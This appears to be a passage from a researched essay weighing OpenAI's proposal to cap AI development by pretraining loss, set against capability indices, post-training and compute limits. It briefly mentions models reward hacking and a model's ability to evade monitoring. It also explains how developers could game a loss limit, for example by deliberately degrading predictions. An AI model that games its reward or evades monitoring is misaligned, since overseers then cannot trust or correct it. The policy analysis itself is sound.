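The argument depends heavily on the true floor, which nobody knows. If the floor is 0.30, the second fall is only moderately more significant than the first. No model could reach 0.68 if the floor were 0.70, so Pachocki's forecast assumes a lower floor.

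The second fall would also be much harder to achieve. With the example exponent of 0.15 used for the scaling laws, removing a fifth of the excess takes four to five times the compute, and removing half takes about a hundred times. A developer would need considerably better methods to achieve the second fall with much less compute.

However, halving the excess loss does not make a model twice as capable, because much of what the model has learned may be rare facts rather than better reasoning.

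### How well the pairings hold up

Together, these mechanisms make it plausible that a small further fall in loss could bring a large new ability. It is harder to establish from Pachocki's pairings whether this has happened at OpenAI.

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, well over a year after GPT-4, and the two had almost the same loss. If the base model already had the ability to reason, as Pachocki believes, making good use of it took a new kind of training. According to Cornelißen, Pachocki argues that perplexity has reliably signaled new abilities. For reasoning models, the signal came so early that nobody could have used it to predict when those abilities would appear.

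In mathematics, some progress came before the fall in loss. Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems* describes an online archive of more than 1,000 Erdős conjectures, 15 of which had moved from "open" to "solved" since Christmas. Eleven of the solutions credited AI. GPT-5.2, whose loss was close to GPT-4's, had been released that December, in 2025. Mathematicians were also using other AI tools, so GPT-5.2 may not have contributed to all eleven, and Erdős's conjectures vary enormously in difficulty. Still, the ability to help with open problems seems to have begun at a loss near 0.90, so the run of solutions at 0.76 looks like the steep part of a curve that was already rising.

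OpenAI's first major result also lacked a control. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*, written after the May announcement, objects that OpenAI had not shown that its earlier models would fail on the same problem. The company might have tried many Erdős problems until one attempt succeeded, and a model already in use might have been able to find the disproof. The August results leave the same doubt because, as Willison notes, OpenAI did not say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

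The October release is better evidence because we know how many problems the model was given. It produced a result on about 9 percent of the 4,000 problems, using on average the equivalent of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing for each result, so a lucky search over a few problems can't explain the results. But this shows a sudden gain only if earlier models did far worse, which OpenAI could test by giving GPT-5.2 the same problems and the same budget. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000. If failed attempts cost about as much, the comparison would cost between $400,000 and $4 million, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size.

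Even this comparison would not isolate the effect of loss, since the newer model also had newer post-training. OpenAI would need to apply the latest post-training to an old base model and the older post-training to a new one. If the old base model then solved nearly as many problems as the newest system, the success in mathematics would be due mainly to post-training. If it solved almost none, Pachocki's explanation would be much stronger. Ivanov finds that open models kept improving over time even at a fixed perplexity, so post-training probably explains at least some of the success.

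### Forecasting an ability before it appears

Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss on OpenAI's axis. This is a little unfair to outsiders, who could predict when models would do something but not at what loss, because OpenAI published the axis only when the abilities were already on it. The remark is more telling about OpenAI's researchers, who had the numbers, because Pachocki still cannot name the abilities he expects between 0.68 and 0.70 on that axis.

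In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and three colleagues asked whether they could use models that only guess on a test to predict when later models will do better. They found that fine-tuning on examples of a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that the shift grows with the number of examples. They fitted a curve to this shift and extrapolated it to predict when the ability would appear without fine-tuning. On four standard tests, including MMLU and a set of mathematical word problems, the method in some cases correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would perform above chance.

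Four times the compute is not far ahead. With the assumed floor of 0.60 and the same example exponent of 0.15, it would lower a loss of 0.76 only to about 0.73, which is still above the range that interests Pachocki. The method also requires a test and worked examples, which a developer has for school mathematics but not for an ability that nobody has thought of.

Forecasts of ordinary test scores also vary in accuracy. Researchers used much smaller models to predict the scores of two models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their predictions were within 2 percentage points on four of eight tests, but missed by an average of 6.9 points on the other four. Scores on those four also varied more between copies of the same model saved close together in training, so part of the error was unavoidable noise.

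For problems with checkable answers, a developer can look for success rates too small to show up on a normal test. If three successive models solve 0.01, 0.1 and 1 percent of a large set of problems, a fourth that solves 10 percent should not surprise anyone, even if the first three scored zero on every public benchmark. However, measuring a rate of 0.01 percent takes tens of thousands of attempts, and the method can't predict abilities that the developer's chosen problems don't test.

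Loss can still rank models without any such list. Kaplan has reservations about using loss as a limit, but he calls it "an excellent research tool" and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pachocki prefers it partly because it can still distinguish between models that have reached the top of every benchmark. A developer that expects its next base model to reach a loss of 0.70 instead of 0.76 can therefore count on a better model overall, but can't tell from the loss whether that model will be able to redesign pretraining or break into a well-defended network. The developer also can't assume that a fall of 0.06 will matter as much as the last fall of that size.

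This uncertainty also makes Pachocki's forecast hard to test. If a model reached 0.69 and did nothing new, he could reply that nobody had looked for the right ability or found the right way to draw it out. Almost any impressive new ability, meanwhile, would seem to confirm the forecast. OpenAI could make it testable by listing candidate abilities before training such a model, running the same tests on the new model and its predecessors, and publishing all the results, including for abilities that did not appear.

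## What the loss of a base model leaves out

A developer that listed candidate abilities in advance would also have to decide which version of the model to test. The loss describes the base model, but people care about what the finished system can do after post-training and with time to reason before it answers. Kaplan bases his main objection to Pachocki on this difference. According to Techkoll, he argues that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains in capability and almost no change in loss.

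### Why the loss stays the same

Developers compute the loss when pretraining ends, before reinforcement learning begins. Measuring it again afterwards would not capture the gain either, because the two stages have different goals. Pretraining lowers the loss on text that already exists. Reinforcement learning maximizes

E[R(answer)]

where the average runs over answers the model itself produces, and R is the reward, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

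Suppose a base model solves a mathematics problem in 10 of 100 attempts. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of the tokens in those ten solutions and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other ninety. After many rounds on many problems, the model may succeed 60 times in 100, because it more often starts with a useful step and checks its work. This does little to help it predict what a programmer typed into a file last year. It may even get worse at that, because people's text includes mistakes and odd choices that the model now gives a lower probability.

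The loss doesn't measure how much a model gains from longer reasoning at run time, because the model is tested only on predicting each next token of existing text and can't write out intermediate steps. Suppose the held-out text contains "17 × 24 = 408". The model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so it has to find 408 in one go after the equals sign. If it gives 408 a probability of 0.30, its loss on that token is 1.20. The same model might do far better if it could first write down 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 and then add them. If each of the three steps were 98 percent reliable, it would reach 408 with a probability of 0.94, equivalent to a loss of 0.06.

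### How a capability index works

To compare finished systems, Kaplan uses a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the best-known one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A plain average of test results would be misleading, because different models have taken different tests and 50 percent on a hard test can be a better result than 90 percent on an easy one. The method instead borrows a formula from the design of school exams:

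expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. For two invented benchmarks with α = 0.1, one with a difficulty of 130 and the other of 150, the formula gives these scores:

| Model's capability | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 12% |
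| 140 | 73% | 27% |
| 150 | 88% | 50% |
| 180 | 99% | 95% |

In practice, a computer takes a large table of results, with many gaps, and finds the capabilities and difficulties that fit it best. A model that scored 73 percent on the easier benchmark and another that scored 27 percent on the harder one would both be rated 140, though they had no test in common. The scale has no natural unit, so by convention Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

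The last row of the table shows that if the model's capability rose from 180 to 190, its score on the easier benchmark would rise by less than half a percentage point, so a few badly written questions could hide the difference. A summary of Anthropic's documentation titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says that most benchmarks were already too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, which made its score less certain. Different reasonable choices of benchmarks can also favour different models.

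Kaplan's figures come from Anthropic's own version, the AECI. According to *Epoch AI*, a companion summary, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models have results on both the internal and the public tests, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with those on Epoch AI's public index. But the scores are close for the two OpenAI reasoning models in Kaplan's argument. Epoch AI puts o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1, and Anthropic puts them at 142.5 and 149.

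### Kaplan's comparisons

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of Kaplan's article, gives the following losses and scores. oaoage gives the same comparisons and lists the scores of the two later Sonnet models as 133 and 140.

| Model | Released | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
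| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 0.902 | 149 |

The losses can be compared only between models from the same company. The index scores are also best compared this way, because Anthropic ran Claude in its best internal configuration but ran OpenAI's models in their public configurations.

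The three Sonnet models gained 10.5 points in eight months without any change in loss. OpenAI gained 22 points in the eleven months between GPT-4o and o3, more than the 20 points that separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of OpenAI's gain to reinforcement learning. Ranking OpenAI's models by loss alone would also have put GPT-4.5 above o3, which scored 12 points higher.

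That last comparison is weaker evidence against Pachocki's argument than it looks, because GPT-4.5 had the better base model but o3 had been trained to reason. Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o is fairer, since neither was a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5, which had the lower loss, scored 10 points higher. The table therefore suggests that both pretraining and reasoning training helped. OpenAI never released a reasoning model built on GPT-4.5, but such a model might have beaten o3.

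The newer figures in 机器之心's account give more support to loss as a measure of capability. They cover four released Claude models from 2026 and three that Anthropic has not released.

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
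| Unreleased model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Each fall in loss came with a higher score, except that the unreleased model from August scored below Opus 5.5 despite its lower loss. Post-training was probably improving over the same months, so lower loss may not explain all of the improvement. The gain for a given fall in loss also varied a great deal. The score rose 4.7 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, when loss fell by 0.002, and 6.9 points between Fable 5.2 and the November model, when loss fell by 0.012.

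### What changed in 2024

Kaplan's pairs fit a broader pattern. According to Epoch AI, the best scores on its index have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), finds that the acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI alone. Anthropic's scores began rising about twice as fast only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that both accelerations had the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. OpenAI's acceleration is a better test of loss as a measure of capability, because it happened while OpenAI's loss was almost flat.

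It is harder to say how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning itself because, as Epoch AI points out, developers increased reinforcement learning, had models write out reasoning tokens and used more computing power on each answer within a few months. One of Epoch AI's four measures, based on a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. On these tasks, a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of task, which may be why progress on it did not speed up. If so, the gains from post-training depend on what developers train for, and an index made up of popular benchmarks may overstate how general those gains are.

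### Ivanov's estimate

Pairs of models cannot show how much post-training usually contributes. Ivanov tried to measure this in a study published on 30 November 2026, carried out at Aether, a research group. He took all the reasoning models with public parameters for which he could find both an ECI score and the base model, leaving out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it did not fit on his machine. This left 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured each base model's loss in a form that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, and fitted

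ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

to the results. The constant c is the one that matters here. It is the number of points by which a model should outscore another with the same loss that came out a year earlier.

Ivanov found c to be 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent interval from 4.8 to 9.0. Loss and release date together accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.90). He then used Epoch AI's method to measure the trend of the best models with public parameters, and got 13.3 points a year. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 35 to 75. Models with the same loss have therefore been improving about half as fast as the best open models overall. This is close to Mowshowitz's remark that perplexity is missing at least half the picture, at least for open models.

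Drastic changes to the method, such as using only one developer's models, could move the estimate, but 52 percent stayed within the margin of error each time. Those margins are wide because there are only 19 models, and several share a developer.

The fit also treats the release date as a stand-in for everything that improved over time apart from loss. That includes better reinforcement learning, but also better use of computing power at run time and training aimed at the benchmarks themselves. Training on answers written by stronger models may also contribute. The leading developers have no stronger model to learn from, so part of the 6.9 points may not apply to them. On the other hand, every model in the sample could already reason, so the study leaves out the largest gain in Kaplan's table, from GPT-4o to o1.

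The ratio mixes two kinds of model as well. The 6.9 points describe the whole sample, while the 13.3 describe only the record-setters.

Ivanov himself doubts that the figure applies to closed models such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, especially if developers stopped lowering the loss and put all their effort into post-training. GPT-6.2 Astra, with a loss of 0.761, scored 176.4, which is 27 points above o3. If the figure did apply, about 11 of those points would have come without any fall in loss and about 16 with one.

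### Whether post-training adds abilities

Pachocki can accept all of these numbers and still defend his view. If later methods are "mostly harnessing" what pretraining created, as he puts it, then GPT-4o's base model already had the abilities that o1 and o3 displayed, and reinforcement learning only made them reliable. Researchers can test this by checking whether a base model occasionally produces, without further training, the solutions that its reasoning version produces regularly.

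The usual measure for this is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For example, a base model might have a 5 percent chance per attempt of solving each of 90 problems in a set of 100, and no chance of solving the other 10. After reinforcement learning, the model might have a 60 percent chance per attempt on each of 70 problems and no chance on the other 30.

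| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 42% |
| 10 | 36% | 70% |
| 100 | 89% | 70% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer. But the base model can solve more of the problems, and it overtakes the trained model after about 30 attempts. In this example, training made the model more reliable and reduced the range of problems it can solve.

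Yang Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), they compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They tested several model families and training methods on mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models did better with many.

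The team also used perplexity to look for new reasoning, by measuring the probability that the base models assigned to the trained models' solutions. These probabilities were fairly high, so the base models would sometimes have written similar solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning comes from the base model and cannot go beyond it.

This is good evidence for Pachocki, with one exception. The team found that distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger model, does add new ways of reasoning. Distillation is a form of post-training, so a developer could use it to give a base model abilities it lacked without changing the base model's published loss.

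High values of k can also overstate a base model's ability. If the answer to a problem is a whole number below 1,000, random guessing has a 63 percent chance of finding it in 1,000 attempts. This is less of a problem for programming tasks, because a program is unlikely to pass a thorough set of tests by luck.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They thought earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few kinds of problem, so they trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The trained model beat the original across a wide range of k, and solved some kinds of problem that the original had failed at every attempt. The gains were largest on the tasks the original did worst. On tasks it already did well, longer training helped less and sometimes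 reduced pass@k, as Yue's team would expect.

Liu's model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and it was not a true base model, because its makers had already distilled a much stronger reasoning model into it. It may also have failed some unfamiliar puzzles because it did not give its answers in the required form. The experiment is better evidence that long reinforcement learning can extend a model's range than evidence that it did so for OpenAI's reasoning models.

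*ProRL* and Yue's study are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen a solution that the model finds at least once. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and gets 16 attempts per round, it has a 0.16 percent chance of finding a solution to learn from. On an easier version that it solves once in 20 attempts, the chance is 56 percent. A developer can therefore train the model on the easier version until it solves it regularly, then move to a slightly harder one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) is named after this kind of ordered training, and its full title adds "Beyond the Base Model", which contradicts Yue's conclusion. Each stage may only draw out what the model could already do after the previous stage, but after many stages the model could be far more capable than it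 was at the start.

Part of the dispute is about words. A language model gives every token some probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts it would produce any proof. In that sense, no training could ever add an ability. The claim that an ability was "already there" only means something with a limit on the number of attempts, and the choice of limit can decide whether the claim is true. If a base model finds a proof once in a hundred attempts, it is natural to call the later training elicitation. If it finds the proof once in a trillion attempts, no developer could ever have found it by sampling, and it makes more sense to say that training created the ability.

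OpenAI could settle the matter for its own models by running GPT-4o's base model 10,000 times on each of the problems that o3 solves. If the base model found nearly all the solutions, Pachocki's account would hold for the most important step in the record. But the result would apply only to the amount of reinforcement learning that OpenAI used in early 2025. Anthropic now trains its models in thousands of different environments, according to 机器之心, and nobody has published a comparable test of models trained at that scale.

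No one yet knows how much further post-training can go without a better base model. The AI forecasters Larsen, Lifland and Westover find it plausible that today's base models are good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). If they are right, post-training could bring the advance Pachocki worries about with no further fall in the base model's loss.

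### The foundation and the finished system

Even if Pachocki is right that reinforcement learning only draws out existing abilities, GPT-4o's loss did not show how many there were. OpenAI got 127, 142.5 and 149 points from almost the same loss, and nothing suggests that 149 was the limit. Pachocki can fairly claim that loss measures the base model. It ranks base models well when their post-training is similar, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning starts. As long as the index has benchmarks hard enough to separate the best models, Kaplan has the better measure of the finished system, which is what people use and what could do harm.

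The two measures have diverged again in 2026, this time in the opposite direction, as OpenAI's loss began to fall faster but the capability indices did not rise faster. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Techkoll reports that METR's researchers think the balance between this skill and the strength of the base model has shifted over time at OpenAI. For overall capability to have kept rising steadily, progress in using tokens would have had to slow at about the time that pretraining sped up. That is possible, since moving researchers and computing power to one leaves less for the other, but the timing would be a convenient coincidence.

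Pachocki's view suggests another explanation, that OpenAI has not yet drawn out everything its newest base models can do. If OpenAI keeps GPT-6.2 Astra's base model and improves post-training enough to raise its score on the index as quickly as it did between GPT-4o and o3, the fall in loss will have created abilities that did not yet show in the index. If the score hardly moves, much of the fall probably came from learning facts and coding habits that help to predict OpenAI's code and little else.

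## Comparing the score between labs and using it as a limit

A limit shared by several companies needs a score that is comparable between them. Loss per token is not, because each company's tokenizer divides text differently. If one tokenizer keeps the name `total` whole and another splits it into `to` and `tal`, the two models' averages cover different numbers of predictions for the same text.

### Tokens of different lengths

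Suppose a model that reads `total` as a single token gives it a probability of 0.25, for a loss of 1.39. A second model splits the name into two tokens, giving `to` a probability of 0.30 and then `tal` 0.83. These multiply to 0.25, so the second model predicts the whole name as well as the first. Its losses, 1.20 and 0.19, add up to the same 1.39, but its average loss per token is about 0.7, half the first model's.

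A fair comparison starts from the total loss on the same text, because the total doesn't depend on how the tokenizer splits it. The table compares two invented models on 1,000 bytes of code. A byte is one character in most code.

| | Tokens | Loss per token | Total loss | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 250 | 0.90 | 225 nats | 0.325 |
| Model B | 220 | 1.00 | 220 nats | 0.317 |

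A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. Model A has the better score per token, with a perplexity of 2.46 against 2.72, but model B would compress the text into a smaller file. The last column comes from

bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Dividing by ln 2 turns nats into bits. The number of bytes is the same for every model, so this score does not depend on the tokenizer.

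Which company a limit stopped first would depend on the unit used. On the day Pachocki's essay came out, Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. If one company needed 300 tokens for 1,000 bytes and another needed 250 (invented figures), a limit of 0.70 nats per token would stop the first at 0.303 bits per byte but let the second continue to 0.252.

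Three OpenAI employees quickly replied that the company was not making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. They are right that the arithmetic is easy, but Davidmanheim's complaint was that a good-faith attempt at a common rule should not leave competitors to explain why it needs adjusting.

The adjustment could also change OpenAI's own curve, unless the chart already corrects for the new tokenizer that came with GPT-4o. According to Mowshowitz, the tokenizer changed from cl100k to o200k, names that refer to vocabularies of about 100,000 and 200,000 tokens. A larger vocabulary has room for longer tokens. If o200k needed 5 percent fewer tokens for OpenAI's test code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal 0.859 in GPT-4's units. The fall from GPT-4 would then be about 0.05 instead of 0.006.

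Tokenizers are unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two companies' published losses. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 and Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237, so for tokenizers alone to explain the gap, Anthropic would need more than three times as many tokens for the same text. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that each company measures on its own data and in its own units. At three or four bytes per token, OpenAI's 0.761 is between 0.19 and 0.25 nats per byte. Anthropic's figure would fall in the same range if it were a loss per byte, but that may be a coincidence, since the code it measures on could also be easier to predict.

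### What a common unit does not fix

Even if two companies both reported bits per byte, they would be testing on different text, and one company's code may have a higher entropy floor than the other's. Outsiders also cannot check the scores, because each company tests its own models on code that nobody else can see. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) treats this as a central weakness of the plan.

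Larsen and colleagues think a third party could "pretty easily" make a shared dataset for all the leading companies. Ivanov assembled nine datasets for his study of open models. For copyright reasons, he published his program without the text, so anyone who collects it again may not get exactly the same files. An official test would need an organization with the right to hold such a collection and companies willing to have their base models scored on it.

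The organization would also have to keep the text out of training. If a model memorized 5 percent of the test and its loss on that part fell from 0.80 to nearly zero, its average loss would fall from 0.80 to 0.76. That is half the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without any improvement on the rest of the test. Private code is less likely than public text to end up in training data, but a company that trains on its own code has to find and remove every copy of the test files. A shared test that many people handled would gradually leak onto the web.

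Replacing the text every year would help, as long as the organization also scored the older models on each new version. Otherwise, a difference in scores caused by the new text could be mistaken for a change in ability.

Under a limit on loss, companies would at least have little reason to cheat through leakage. Having seen the questions helps a company competing for the best benchmark result, but a lower score wouldn't help a company trying to stay within the limit. Leaked text would more likely be an accident that made a model look closer to the limit than it was.

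Even if labs test their models on the same clean text, they still have to choose what it includes. Suppose model C trained on more code and model D on more prose. The scores are invented and given in bits per byte.

| | Code | Prose | Test with half code | Test with three-quarters code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model D | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Model D scores better on the balanced test, and model C scores better on the one with more code. Whoever sets the proportions therefore has some influence over which company reaches the limit first. The proportions probably matter little when models differ greatly in strength, as Ivanov's correlations suggest, but they could easily matter when two leading companies' scores are a few hundredths apart.

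### The proposal for common limits

In a few sentences of his essay, which Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki proposes that developers adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and commit not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to the current method of monitoring models' chains of thought. An industry standard would specify the first limit and what developers had to achieve before going beyond it. He hopes that further limits would follow in the same way.

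Stanciuc reports that Pachocki gives no value or start date for the first limit. A limit just above 0.70 would fit his forecast of new abilities, but he does not propose one. He also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models by the time anyone first uses them, and on how to check each other's safety claims.

Pachocki told MIT Technology Review, in an interview published on 7 December, that "we must establish a stopping point". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026), he wants rivals to act together because a company that slowed down alone might hand control of the technology to one that did not. He prefers perplexity because ordinary benchmarks are open to interpretation and companies can game them.

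OpenAI's leaders support the idea. Altman called common limits "very wise" and hoped the field could agree on them. He linked them to the White House Accords, under which AI companies had promised to set standards and best practices for safety. On 30 November he and Brockman published an essay. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes it as a call for agreed limits on superintelligence, with safeguards in place before each step up.

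Loss has a practical advantage for limits that come in steps. A developer can forecast it from smaller training runs and measure it during the main run, and so could stop training before exceeding a limit. Many capability tests give useful results only after post-training, when the powerful base model already exists.

### Loss instead of computing power

Governments and researchers have more often proposed limits on training compute. A company can calculate compute before training, without choosing any test text, and the number does not depend on a tokenizer. But compute measures what goes into training, and better methods can produce a more capable model from the same amount. LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, warned in 2025 that training compute thresholds may become obsolete as algorithms improve.

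Recent models suggest that this has begun to happen. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, another founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. These included some of the most capable models of the year. A limit of 10^26 operations would not have applied to them, and an outsider who estimated their abilities from the presumed size of Anthropic's training runs would have started from too high a number.

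Suppose better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given loss to a third of the previous year's level every year. After two years, a limit of 10^26 operations would allow a model that would originally have taken 9 × 10^26. A limit on loss would not loosen like this, because a better method lowers the loss just as extra compute does. Tenobrus, who works at METR and was speaking personally, made this argument for Pachocki's measure in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. Tenobrus was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing AI but thought it much better than compute alone, since efficiency gains seem to be a large part of the recent acceleration.

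Compute is easier for outsiders to check than loss, because large training runs need chips and electricity. To verify a loss, an inspector needs the base model and the test text. A limit based on loss would be more relevant to capability than one based on compute, but inspectors would depend more on the companies to check it.

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, prefers caps on compute for another reason. He thinks a limit should hold back AI research and development as a whole. Under a limit on finished models, companies can keep discovering better training methods and save them for later, which Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. A company could report a loss of 0.70 for a year while its methods became good enough to reach 0.60, and the reported score wouldn't show how quickly the loss would fall once the limit was lifted. Someone could also steal the methods and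 use them at once.

Kaplan raises the same problem, according to Lorica. Larsen and colleagues would extend the proposal to limit progress on pretraining methods, though ideas are harder to measure than models. They also note that almost every way of slowing AI creates some kind of overhang. For example, if companies agreed to move computing power away from AI development, they could later move it back.

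### Raising the loss on purpose

Companies have had little reason so far to make their models' loss look worse than it is, but a limit would give them one. Stein-Perlman expects that developers could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities they care about. He calls perplexity "very Goodhartable", a reference to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people are rewarded for meeting a target.

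In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never outputs the letter Z gives a probability of zero to every token that contains one. Since −ln p grows without bound as p approaches zero, a single Z in the test text makes both the loss and the perplexity infinite. The model would therefore meet any limit on how low loss may go, yet it could be arbitrarily capable at anything that doesn't require a Z.

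Nobody would be fooled by an infinite score, but a company could do something similar on a smaller scale. Suppose that 4 percent of the tokens in a test are line breaks that a model predicts with near certainty. If its developer altered the model to give each of them a probability of only 0.05, the average loss would rise by

0.04 × (−ln 0.05) ≈ 0.12

A model with a true loss of 0.68 would then score 0.80. Its knowledge of mathematics would be the same, and a little more training could restore the line breaks before customers used it.

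Kaplan likewise argues that a developer could keep the loss high without harming the finished model. According to oaoage, he points out that a company's training setup or the evaluation format can change the number. Format can matter because a model usually predicts the start of a file worse than the rest, since it does not yet know what the file is about. Suppose its average loss is 1.20 on the first 1,000 tokens and 0.70 after that. If the tester cuts the text into pieces of 2,000 tokens, the overall loss is 0.95. With pieces of 20,000 tokens, it is 0.725. If a rule barred models with a loss below 0.80, the same model would be allowed under the first test and barred under the second.

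A standard could specify the length of the pieces, but specifying which version of a model counts as the base model would be harder. A company might stop pretraining early, record the loss, and then continue training on similar text and call it post-training. The standard would have to cover the lowest loss reached at any stage of training, whatever the company calls that stage.

Larsen and colleagues point to changes that companies might make for good reasons. A developer could train a model to predict several tokens at once or to fill in gaps in the middle of text, and either could make the model's next-token loss a less accurate measure of what it has learned. A company could also use an unusual tokenizer, or add training data that worsens the model's predictions on the test in a way that is hard to undo with further training. It may be unclear whether any of these changes is cheating.

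They propose technical auditors who would read a company's training programs and inspect its datasets. The auditors could also train the model briefly to bring out abilities that the company had hidden. In the line-break example, this training should lower the loss again, which would give the auditors evidence of the manipulation and a better estimate of the model's true loss.

Davidmanheim replied to Stein-Perlman that a base model's perplexity is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, although a company could easily game it by sabotaging its own results on one dataset. Larsen and colleagues prefer perplexity to a promise to argue convincingly that a model is safe, because the loss is at least a definite number. They expect that someone would notice the worst abuses and that developers could then amend the standard.

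A low loss on clean text is good evidence that a base model predicts well, because it is hard to fake. But a company would show that it has kept to a limit by reporting a high loss, which is easy to fake. A high loss is therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless, unless the company is trustworthy or an outsider has checked. Pachocki's historical curve is more credible than a compliance report would be, since OpenAI trained most of those models before anyone proposed limiting their loss.

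### The push towards reinforcement learning

A company could also keep to the limit honestly and focus on post-training, which can greatly raise ability while the loss stays the same. Kaplan warns that if developers capped only pretraining, companies would scale up reinforcement learning, and "that may be a more dangerous path".

A model rewarded for reaching a result can learn to get the reward in ways nobody intended, which is one reason to take the warning seriously. A cap on pretraining could slow overall progress but cause more of the remaining progress to come from the method whose effects on behaviour worry Kaplan more.

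Using the score as a limit would also weaken the link between loss and capability that the limit depends on. In the past, models with a lower loss were on average more capable, partly because developers improved pretraining and post-training over the same years. If every leading company stopped just short of the limit, their models' losses would be nearly identical. The remaining differences in ability would come from things the loss does not measure, so the score would no longer help rank the models.

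If Ivanov's estimate for open models also held for the leading companies, a cap on loss could at best halve the speed of AI progress. He adds that half the speed may be better than no slowdown, and might even be the right amount. His estimate assumes that post-training keeps improving at its usual rate. Kaplan expects companies to put more work into post-training once they can no longer improve pretraining, so a cap could slow progress less than Ivanov's estimate suggests.

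### Several measures and outside evaluators

Kaplan wants to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, from happening without human oversight. Loss alone is too indirect a measure for that purpose. According to oaoage, he would track a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's capability index already provides one way to measure overall capability. Anthropic would share its data with OpenAI and other companies.

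A company would find it harder to manipulate several measures at once. Spoiling a model's predictions of line breaks would raise its loss but not change its mathematics results, so the capability index would still show how strong the model was. Expanding reinforcement learning to avoid the loss limit would raise the model's index score. Using several measures works only if the limit applies as soon as any one of them reaches its threshold. If all of them had to reach their thresholds, a company could escape the limit by manipulating whichever was easiest to manipulate.

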